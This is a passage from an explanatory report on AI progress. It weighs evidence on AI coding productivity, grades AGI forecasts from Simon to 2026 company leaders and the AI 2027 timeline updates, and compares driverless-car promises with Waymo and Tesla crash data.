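Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. If we treat the 180% increase as a speedup (k = 2.8) and assume coding had taken 36% of the time needed for a release, the formula gives G = 1.30, which matches the rise in releases. This is only an illustration, because more coding activity is not the same as faster coding, and 180% is the top of a range.

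The other explanation for such a gap is that much of the extra code is worth little. If so, releasing it would bring customers little benefit, whereas a bottleneck would create a growing queue of finished changes. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, so most of the added work got through. The company had relieved its bottleneck by having machines do much of the review. Data on sales or customers' use of the new features would help show whether the extra code was valuable.

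Evidence on newer models consists mostly of usage figures. OpenAI found that weekly requests per active business user to its most advanced models rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, Newsroom America reports. Businesses presumably find these models useful, but a request may replace work or add to it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related freelance projects. Both companies benefit from that finding, and it concerns demand for work, not how much of it people completed. The trials and company records described above all predate the models released since September 2026, so it is still largely unknown how much those models help people or raise output.

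### Individual successes

Companies often support claims about AI with a single impressive project. In one case, AI reportedly helped port the 535,496 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in 11 days. Porting a program means rewriting it for another language or system, and people would normally take far longer to port one of that size.

A single success shows that an AI system can do a task of that kind, but not how often it would succeed, how much help it needed or what happened when it failed. A system with a 5% chance of success at each attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar objection to developers who submit AI-written papers to conferences, since a developer can report the acceptances and omit the rejections.

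A port is a favourable case for AI because the old program shows exactly how the new one should behave, and programmers can compare the two automatically. Someone designing a new product has no earlier program to compare it with.

Engineers who have AI write most of their code do not necessarily work several times as fast. In the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests carried an AI label by the end of the study, but output per developer had roughly doubled at most. Engineers still have to decide what to build and check the result, and some of the AI's code would not otherwise have been written. Anthropic's report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026 is therefore compatible with its finding that the pace of its research had not shown a sustained doubling.

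OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the post-training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page safety report does not mention this contribution. Without a comparable project done by people alone, the "several weeks" figure depends on an estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken. The developers in METR's first trial made similar estimates about their own tasks and were wrong even about whether AI would save them time.

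## The record of predictions that general AI is near

Researchers have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed. Grading a forecast requires knowing who made it, when, for what date and under which definition. A forecast is met if the event, as the forecaster defined it, happened by the predicted date, and missed if the date passed without it. It is open if the date lies ahead, and too vague if its wording leaves no way to tell whether it came true. Sceptics also make predictions, but less often give dates.

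### Predictions from the 1950s to the 1970s

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made the best-known early forecast, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Writers usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016) dates it to 1960 in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* No machine had this capability by 1980 or 1985, the two possible deadlines. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical surroundings and face-to-face services, so he may not have meant that a machine could fully replace them. In 1957 he had made a clearer forecast, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 30 years late.

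I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, made three predictions about machine intelligence, revising the date each time, and all three were wrong. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years.

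The most extreme early forecast is probably not genuine. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Muehlhauser collected the evidence against the quotation. Minsky denied it when the article appeared and later called it made up. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said that many of its direct quotes were imaginary or out of context, and that Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen. The article also misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky first denied the quotation before the forecast had failed, so its failure cannot explain that first denial. In 1967 he had made a much milder forecast, writing that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved"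 within a generation. On most readings, that forecast was wrong.

Most of their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence in machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The early 1980s brought another boom, but Muehlhauser thinks it was mainly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. A large collection of forecasts, compiled later, contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from the years between 1971 and 1992. Researchers have therefore not been promising it continuously for 70 years, though people sometimes suggest they have.

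The critics of the time also had a mixed record. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the librarian Mortimer Taube would both get credit for doubting Simon's date, but only Dreyfus gave good reasons. He argued in 1965 that the methods then in use would not lead to human-like intelligence. Muehlhauser finds Dreyfus's reasons largely correct and impressive in hindsight, but can't be sure he would have seen this in 1965. Taube doubted AI partly because he thought a theorem in logic ruled out intelligent machines, but he never explained why it wouldn't also rule out intelligent brains.

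### Ninety-five forecasts

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tried to study such predictions systematically, using a database of 257 statements about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the midpoint if someone gave a range. The most common forecast was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

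Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which reanalyzed a cleaned version of the data, found practically no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI.

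Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result, that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, is based on a mistake. They reported that 34% of experts and 39% of non-experts chose a date 16 to 25 years ahead. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data didn't record who was an expert. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and they accept the correction.

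Armstrong then divided the forecasters by field. Researchers who worked specifically on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their forecasts, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. They put it more than 75 years away in 8% of their forecasts, compared with 23% for the others. The groups are small, and people who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to make it their career.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that recent predictions looked like the 15 that had already failed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because general AI did not exist in 2012. Every prediction whose date had passed by then had therefore failed, however careful the forecaster.

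The collection isn't a fair sample of opinion either. After AI Impacts removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries, 65 forecasts remained, and Muehlhauser traced about 70% of them to three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s and one blogger's interviews. AI Impacts also found that dates in public statements were roughly a decade earlier than those in surveys of similar people. People with a surprising date are more likely to announce it, so the forecasts that reach the news are probably skewed early.

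### Company leaders since 2024

The statements of AI company leaders are among the most public forecasts of all. These grades reflect the position in late November 2026:

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably within a year or two | Missed |
| April 2024 | Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than all humans working together with computers, in about five years | Open until 2029 |
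| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | Too vague |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | Missed |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | AI to match Nobel laureates in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |
| March 2025 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI in five to ten years | Open until 2035 |
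| September 2026 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI | People may later date AGI to about this time | Too vague |
| September 2026 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | "AGI has arrived" | Too vague |

Quartz reported Musk's forecast together with his definition. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had also offered Musk a bet in 2022, offered to bet him $1 million that AI would not be smarter than humans by the end of 2025. He complained that computers have been "smarter" than people in some ways for decades, so the terms needed tightening. But in July 2026, after both of Musk's dates, the best system still failed 84% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and a machine smarter than the smartest human should have done better.

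AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a tracker with no named author, also counts Altman's forecast as missed. That seems harsh, since he wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce and didn't say how many would or how much work they would do. Amodei's forecast about code was more specific, and it failed. The six months ended in September 2025, and as late as May 2026 Anthropic put Claude's share of its own merged code at over 80%. He was wrong by many months, though the share did rise quickly.

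The tracker had settled five forecasts by September 2026. Only one, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came true. Since the site aims to log the loudest predictions, its 20% hit rate is probably lower than that of a random sample of forecasts.

The two statements from September 2026 are about the present, so judging them depends more on the definition of AGI than on a date. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman also welcomed people to "the AGI era", according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*. But Astra completed only about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so his suggestion lacks support under the definition in OpenAI's charter, though it could be right under a looser one.

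Huang's statement is even harder to assess. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he had already announced AGI once in 2026. TechRadar reports that he called the term effectively meaningless shortly before the second announcement. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* quotes his post, which says that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and ends with "400K GPUs coming online next."

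Nvidia sells those processors, and the other speakers lead companies that need investors to believe in rapid progress. Unsupported claims from any of them therefore deserve less weight. The claims may still be true, and these people see unreleased models before anyone else. Some sceptics also have interests, because they sell books or work on rival approaches to AI.

### The reception of GPT-5

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a release that disappointed people because of their expectations. When OpenAI launched it in August 2025, Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD and called it a significant step towards AGI. He didn't say it was AGI, and he pointed out that it could not keep learning after its release.

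Many users were unimpressed by GPT-5. On the first day, a fault in the software that chose which version of the model answered made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was. OpenAI had also withdrawn GPT-4o, an older model that some customers liked, but restored it for paying users within days. Critics including Marcus took the launch as a sign that progress was stalling.

The description "like an expert with a PhD" is too vague to grade. The critics' inference held up poorly, because the steepest gains on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 came in the following 13 months. A poor launch is some evidence about the product and the company's promises, but little evidence about the next model.

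### The sceptics' record

Marcus would have won his bet with Musk if Musk had accepted it, but he was wrong about mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's recent success on unsolved problems, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". AI has since produced hundreds of claimed solutions and a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

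Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in a 2022 interview that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. Language models could answer a question about this within about a year. His broader claim, that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, has no date and can't yet be judged. That may not change, because developers keep adding other components to the models, and LeCun could fairly say that the result is no longer just a language model.

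The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and grades himself on them every year. One is that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. Such a robot could prove him wrong on any day before then, but nobody can confirm that he was right until 2048. A prediction of AGI by 2030, by contrast, could be confirmed early but can't be proved wrong until the deadline passes. At any moment, therefore, optimists will have more predictions already proved wrong than sceptics with equally good judgment.

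Some sceptics have changed their minds. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls thinking that several acquaintances, including a co-founder of Anthropic, were unwise to devote their careers to AI. He says their choice worked out better than he could have imagined. His examples are people who became prominent, so they can't show how often such choices work out.

### Expert panels and superforecasters

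Panels avoid some of these problems because the organisers write the questions in advance and record everyone's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called LEAP, whose members include AI experts and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting world events. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. For example, the experts' median forecast for 2026 was a score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. A model had already scored 33% on an earlier set of problems.

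Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and has compared several of its forecasts with results:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, above most others) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
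| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro and the institute gives 33%, probably because the problem sets or difficulty levels differ, so the size of the forecast's error is uncertain. Developers could also have tuned their models to the first two tests. But the revenue forecast was too low as well, and benchmark tuning can't produce $100 billion in revenue.

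Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he has a stake in the conclusion that others were too cautious. But he also lists his own errors, such as giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematical problem by the end of 2027. He thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. The panels underestimated models' benchmark scores and revenue, but Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

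Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, followed by AI experts. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. He suggests that when they promised something in six months, listeners should have expected it in 6 to 18 months. That rule fits Amodei's forecast about code reasonably well. But Todd's analysis covers only 18 months, and nobody knows whether the rule holds for forecasts of something as loosely defined as AGI.

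The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came 28 years before that date. A mathematician chose the approach, so a strict judge might say that AI has not yet solved such a problem alone. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the same hypothesis as an example of how hard it is to predict insight, and took its age as a hint that it was probably not close to being solved.

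Experts have also predicted some advances too late. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in Asterisk, compares a 2016 survey of AI researchers with later events. AI could write simple Python programs in 2021, five years before the median forecast, and could give good answers to open-ended questions four years before the forecast. But the researchers had expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020. Neither had happened when Alexander made the comparison. Because the survey's errors ran in both directions, moving every forecast earlier or later would not have fixed them.

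The wording of a question can affect forecasts of general AI more than the evidence does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted under human direction, describes a 2023 survey in which the median researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only in 2116. Firms need time to adopt a technology, but a delay of 69 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view of either date. According to the review, asking about the same milestone in a different way can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

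### *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published a month-by-month scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI automates programming and then AI research during 2027, and far surpasses people soon afterwards. The group considered 2027 the most likely year, although its members' median dates were later.

At first, events seemed to lag behind the scenario. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reports that the group moved its dates back in December 2025, when its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave a new date of "around 2030". 一色 (2026), in the Japanese article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the new model's central estimates as May 2031 for automated programming and July 2034 for superintelligence, and calls this a delay of about four years. Part of that delay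 comes from comparing the scenario's most likely year with the model's central estimate, or median. The median is later whenever a forecaster thinks AI could take much longer than expected but not much less time.

The group has also graded the scenario against events. It first put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace and later at about 75%, and Todd cites a range of 70% to 90% from August 2026. If the pace were constant, an event due 24 months after publication would take

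24 / 0.65 ≈ 37 months, or 24 / 0.75 = 32 months

which moves it from April 2027 to May 2028 or December 2027. The scenario assumes that progress speeds up as AI helps with research, so a lag in the early months might grow or vanish. One of its figures was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

The group has since moved its dates earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. One reason was that time horizons appeared to grow faster on METR's revised set of tasks. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and cut his estimate of the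 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. That cut is a judgment about what the milestone requires, and would have moved the date even if no measurement had changed.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge this weakness. They say it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, by assuming that the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

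u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) · 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is today's uplift and d is the doubling time. Suppose an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 5 and d is six months. If today's uplift is 1.5, the excess over 1 has to grow from 0.5 to 4, which takes three doublings, or 18 months. If it is really 1.25, the growth takes four doublings, or 24 months. METR's first productivity trial found that developers could be wrong even about whether AI was speeding them up, so an error of this size is easy to imagine.

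In November 2026 the group shortened its timelines sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the AI-driven part of the acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI.

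Taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale reproduces the AI-driven speedup, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. But METR said it would not be surprised by an overall figure from 1.3 to 3, and the same calculation on that range gives an AI-driven speedup between 1.2 and 2.4. The five-month lead is therefore very uncertain, and it concerns only one company and one part of the scenario. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He thinks many forecasters are correcting for evidence they should have used months earlier.

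### How far the dates move

Moving a date is reasonable when new evidence arrives, but a date that keeps receding deserves suspicion. A simple measure of this is drift:

D = (months by which the predicted date moved later) / (months between the forecasts)

A figure of 0 means that the predicted date has not changed. A figure of 1 means that the event always remains the same number of years away, such as 20. A negative figure means that the predicted date has moved earlier.

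| Forecast | Change in date | Time between forecasts | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good, 1962 to 1970 | 16 years later | 8 years | 2.0 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | 16 months later | 11 months | 1.5 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | 3 months later | 11.5 months | 0.3 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 to 2023 | 13 years earlier | about 1 year | −13 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2047 to 2042 | 5 years earlier | just over 1 year | about −4 |
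| Kokotajlo, automated coder, to April 2026 | about 17 months earlier | about 3 months | about −6 |

Metaculus is a website that pools its users' forecasts. The forecast dates for its two questions have moved later while those in the surveys moved earlier, and one reason may be the questions' detailed criteria. The "weakly general" question requires a single system to pass several specified tests, including a form of the Turing test and an old Atari game, so the date can move later just because nobody has run the tests. But Sarma and colleagues report that over a longer period, Metaculus forecasts moved from about 50 years away to about five.

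If the drift D stayed constant, an event forecast to be R months away would arrive after R / (1 − D) months. A forecast of six years with a drift of 0.3 would take about 8.6 years to come true, and one with a drift of 1 or more never would. With Kokotajlo's drift, an event forecast to be two years away would arrive in three and a half months, which is absurd. Drift over a few months therefore describes how unsettled a forecast is, and one can't extrapolate it.

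Nor is a drift of 1 proof of bad forecasting. Suppose that AGI depends on a breakthrough with the same small chance λ of happening each year. The chance of still waiting after t years is e^(−λt), and the median wait is

ln 2 / λ

however long people have already waited. With λ at 3.5% a year, a perfect forecaster would say "20 years" in 1960 and again in 2000. AI Impacts found something like this across the whole collection, where the distance to AI hardly depended on when the forecaster was speaking. But half of such forecasts should come true within 20 years. The chance of three failures in a row is one in eight, so 60 years of waiting counts against the early forecasters without quite ruling them out.

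Sarma and colleagues consider the recent shift towards earlier dates a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. Their agreement is weaker evidence if all three respond to the same news, or if survey respondents have read the models. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in April 2026 it moved them earlier. These changes look more like strong reactions to a few months of data than a fixed bias.

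### What a failed forecast implies

People often argue that AGI can't be near because so many earlier forecasts were wrong. Bayes' rule shows what is right and wrong about this. Let p be the probability, on all other evidence, that AGI will arrive within two years. Let h be the chance that company leaders would say so if it were true, and f the chance that they would say so if it were false. After they have said it,

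new odds = p / (1 − p) × h / f

Suppose other evidence puts the probability that AGI is near at 20% (p), and AI leaders would say it is near 90% of the time when it is (h). If they would say so only 30% of the time when it isn't (f), their statement raises the probability to 43%. If they would say the same thing regardless, f is also 90% and the probability stays at 20%. False alarms can make a statement uninformative, but they don't lower the probability below what the other evidence supports. Someone who thinks Musk's record makes AGI less likely would have to believe that he predicts it less often when it is close than when it isn't.

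A failed forecast can be more informative when it came with reasons. Simon and his colleagues thought the principles behind great chess would turn out to be the principles of general intelligence. The programs that eventually mastered chess could do little else, which refuted the theory as well as the date. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 magazine article that calls this mistake the "first-step fallacy", in which people take a simple program that works for the beginnings of an intelligent machine. The same objection applies to anyone who infers general intelligence from a benchmark score or one brilliant proof.

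The reasons behind current forecasts have held up better so far. Todd argued in 2025 that four sources of progress, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, would keep working until 2028, and so far they have. Forecasts of intermediate steps have mostly been too cautious, or too early by months rather than decades. Forecasters in the 1960s, by contrast, had few such steps to check. But this record supports forecasts about programming and mathematics much more than forecasts about work in general, where the panels have been right to expect slow change.

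Some of the latest predictions are unusually precise, so it should be clear fairly soon whether they were right. Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong if development continues at full speed and the leading AI company still wants its human researchers on 1 January 2028. If governments or AI companies slow development before then, the forecast can't be judged, because it assumes that development continues at full speed.

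## Driverless cars as a comparison case

In the 2010s, company leaders promised driverless cars about as confidently as some now promise general AI. Most of their deadlines have passed, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so one can check both the promises and the doubts against results. Sceptics, including Rodney Brooks and Gary Marcus, have long cited driverless cars as a warning about general AI.

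### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Levels 0 and 1, a person does all or most of the driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, explains the higher levels in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

| Level | What the car does | What the person does | Example |
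|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road at all times | Ford's BlueCruise, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| 3 | Drives in specified conditions | Stays in the driver's seat and takes over on request | Very rare |
| 4 | Drives in specified conditions | Nothing | Waymo's taxis |
| 5 | Drives in all conditions | Nothing | None exists |

The main difference between Levels 2 and 4 is who has to notice a mistake. A Level 2 car may go for weeks without needing help, but its driver still has to watch for mistakes the whole time. The levels don't measure how much driving a system can handle, since a Level 4 car might work in one district or across a whole country.

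### Promises and outcomes

Elon Musk has predicted self-driving Teslas almost every year since 2013. These are some of his clearest predictions:

| Date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Cars drive 90% of miles themselves within three years | Missed |
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | Missed |
| October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York, without a touch of the controls, by the end of 2017 | Missed |
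| April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Missed |
| July 2020 | Basic functions for Level 5 in 2020 | Missed |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy in 2023 | Missed |
| January 2025 | A paid, unsupervised service in Austin in June 2025 | Began on 22 June, but with safety monitors |
| July 2025 | Autonomous ride-hailing for probably half the US population by the end of 2025 | Missed |
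| January 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the United States by the end of 2026 | Open |

Between December 2015 and May 2023, Musk moved his predicted date for full autonomy from about the end of 2017 to the end of 2023. The date slipped six years in just under seven and a half years, a drift of about 0.8 by the measure applied earlier to AGI forecasts. Musk often added that the timing depended on regulators. But regulation can't be the whole explanation, because Tesla still had safety monitors in its Austin cars at the end of 2025, while Waymo had run cars there without drivers since 2024.

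Some of his short-term predictions were more accurate. In June 2025 he said a new Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer on the 28th. One did make the trip, about 15 miles, but this was a demonstration that had to work only once.

Other companies missed their dates too, so Musk's optimism doesn't explain all of the error. Brooks recalls in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, once hoped driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel in ride-hailing service by 2021, but its self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, planned to open a taxi service in San Francisco in 2019 but postponed it that summer.

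Cruise eventually ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In October 2023 one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise stopped driverless operation that month, and its parent company, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis at the end of 2024. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) says this crash and one in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down two programmes. A developer of driverless cars may therefore need a very low failure rate to stay in business.

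### The services in November 2026

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By 1 September 2026 it was operating in 13 metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). In October, its parent company said it was operating in 15 major cities. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports a further expansion late that month. Waymo says it completes more than 500,000 paid rides a week.

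Data from California's regulator provide a partial check on this. They show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger.

Tesla runs a much smaller service. By November 2026 it offered rides without a safety monitor in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, while its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had safety drivers. In October, 811 Teslas were authorised to operate without a driver in Texas, including 449 Cybercabs, which have two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. Musk had promised a million robotaxis for 2020. Tesla's robotaxis had driven over 3.3 million miles without supervision. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of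 June, about 80 times as many. Americans drive more than ten thousand times Waymo's total in one year.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes over those 271.3 million miles, in five urban areas, with estimates for human drivers in the same places:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
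| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures include crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, but only 48% fewer in front-to-rear collisions. The intersection figure is based on only about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected of human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%.

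Waymo's own researchers developed the method, but journals have published versions of it after peer review. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them. The earlier study found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and the later one extended the comparison to 56.7 million. The reduction in injury crashes has stayed about the same while the distance grew 38-fold and the service expanded, so the first result is less likely to have been luck.

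Crash rates for people and robotaxis are hard to compare because the reporting rules differ. Until June 2025, federal rules required the operators of driverless cars to report almost any contact. People generally have to tell the police about a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 in damage, and they fail to report roughly half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. Waymo corrects the human rate for unreported injury crashes. Without this correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

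In an independent study, Teoh and two colleagues at IIHS read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They thought 22% of the crashes possibly met this standard. By that count, Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same urban areas. The study has not yet been peer reviewed and the judgments are subjective, but the result is close to those of other methods.

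In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, one of its best results, whereas Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The results differ partly because they count different kinds of crash, but also because they use different human benchmarks. Waymo assumes that people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the places where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, an average for an urban area that includes Oakland and other surroundings, with no correction for unreported crashes. A benchmark for dense city streets seems fairer, but the exact percentage depends on which benchmark is used. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is still 47% below the lower human benchmark.

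Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. That explains some of the reduction in injuries but not the similar reduction in crashes that set off airbags. Waymo is also compared with average human driving, which includes drunk and distracted driving, rather than with a careful driver. Its cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The results are therefore good evidence that Waymo is safer than typical drivers on the city streets it serves, but weak evidence about other roads or companies.

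### Nine crashes in Austin

Tesla's early results show how imprecise a crash rate estimated from a small sample can be. Its Austin service reported nine crashes in about 500,000 miles in 2025, or one per 55,000 miles. If crashes occur at random at a steady rate, nine crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 29,000 miles to one per 122,000.

In January 2026 the news site Electrek compared Tesla's figure with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, which would make Tesla's crash rate about nine times the human rate. But the human figure appears to count crashes, while Tesla's counts vehicles in crashes, and most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's safety page gives national figures for 2022 of 5.9 million police-reported crashes and 10.5 million vehicles involved, over 3.2 trillion miles. The average vehicle was therefore in a police-reported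 crash about once every 300,000 miles, and Tesla's rate is about 5.5 times that.

It's also unclear how many of Tesla's nine crashes a person would have reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in Austin at 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles, or about 1.7 over the distance Tesla drove. If all nine Tesla crashes would have been reported, Tesla's rate was clearly higher. If only 22% would have been, as in the IIHS sample, Tesla had about two, which is no evidence of a difference. At least six of the nine would have to count to rule out the human rate with 95% confidence. The share was probably above 22%, because shortly before Tesla's service began, federal rules stopped requiring reports of the most trivial contacts.

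A safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat of each car with a button that stopped it. A monitor who pressed the button in time prevented a crash, so the record doesn't show how often the software would have crashed alone. Tesla's later miles without monitors should be more informative. At the human rate for Austin, 3.3 million miles would produce between 11 and 12 police-reportable crashes, but a count from about 5 to 19 would still be compatible with human performance.

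### Why the last improvements take longest

A drive is a long series of decisions, and one bad decision can ruin it. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability that it completes n steps in a row is

P = pⁿ

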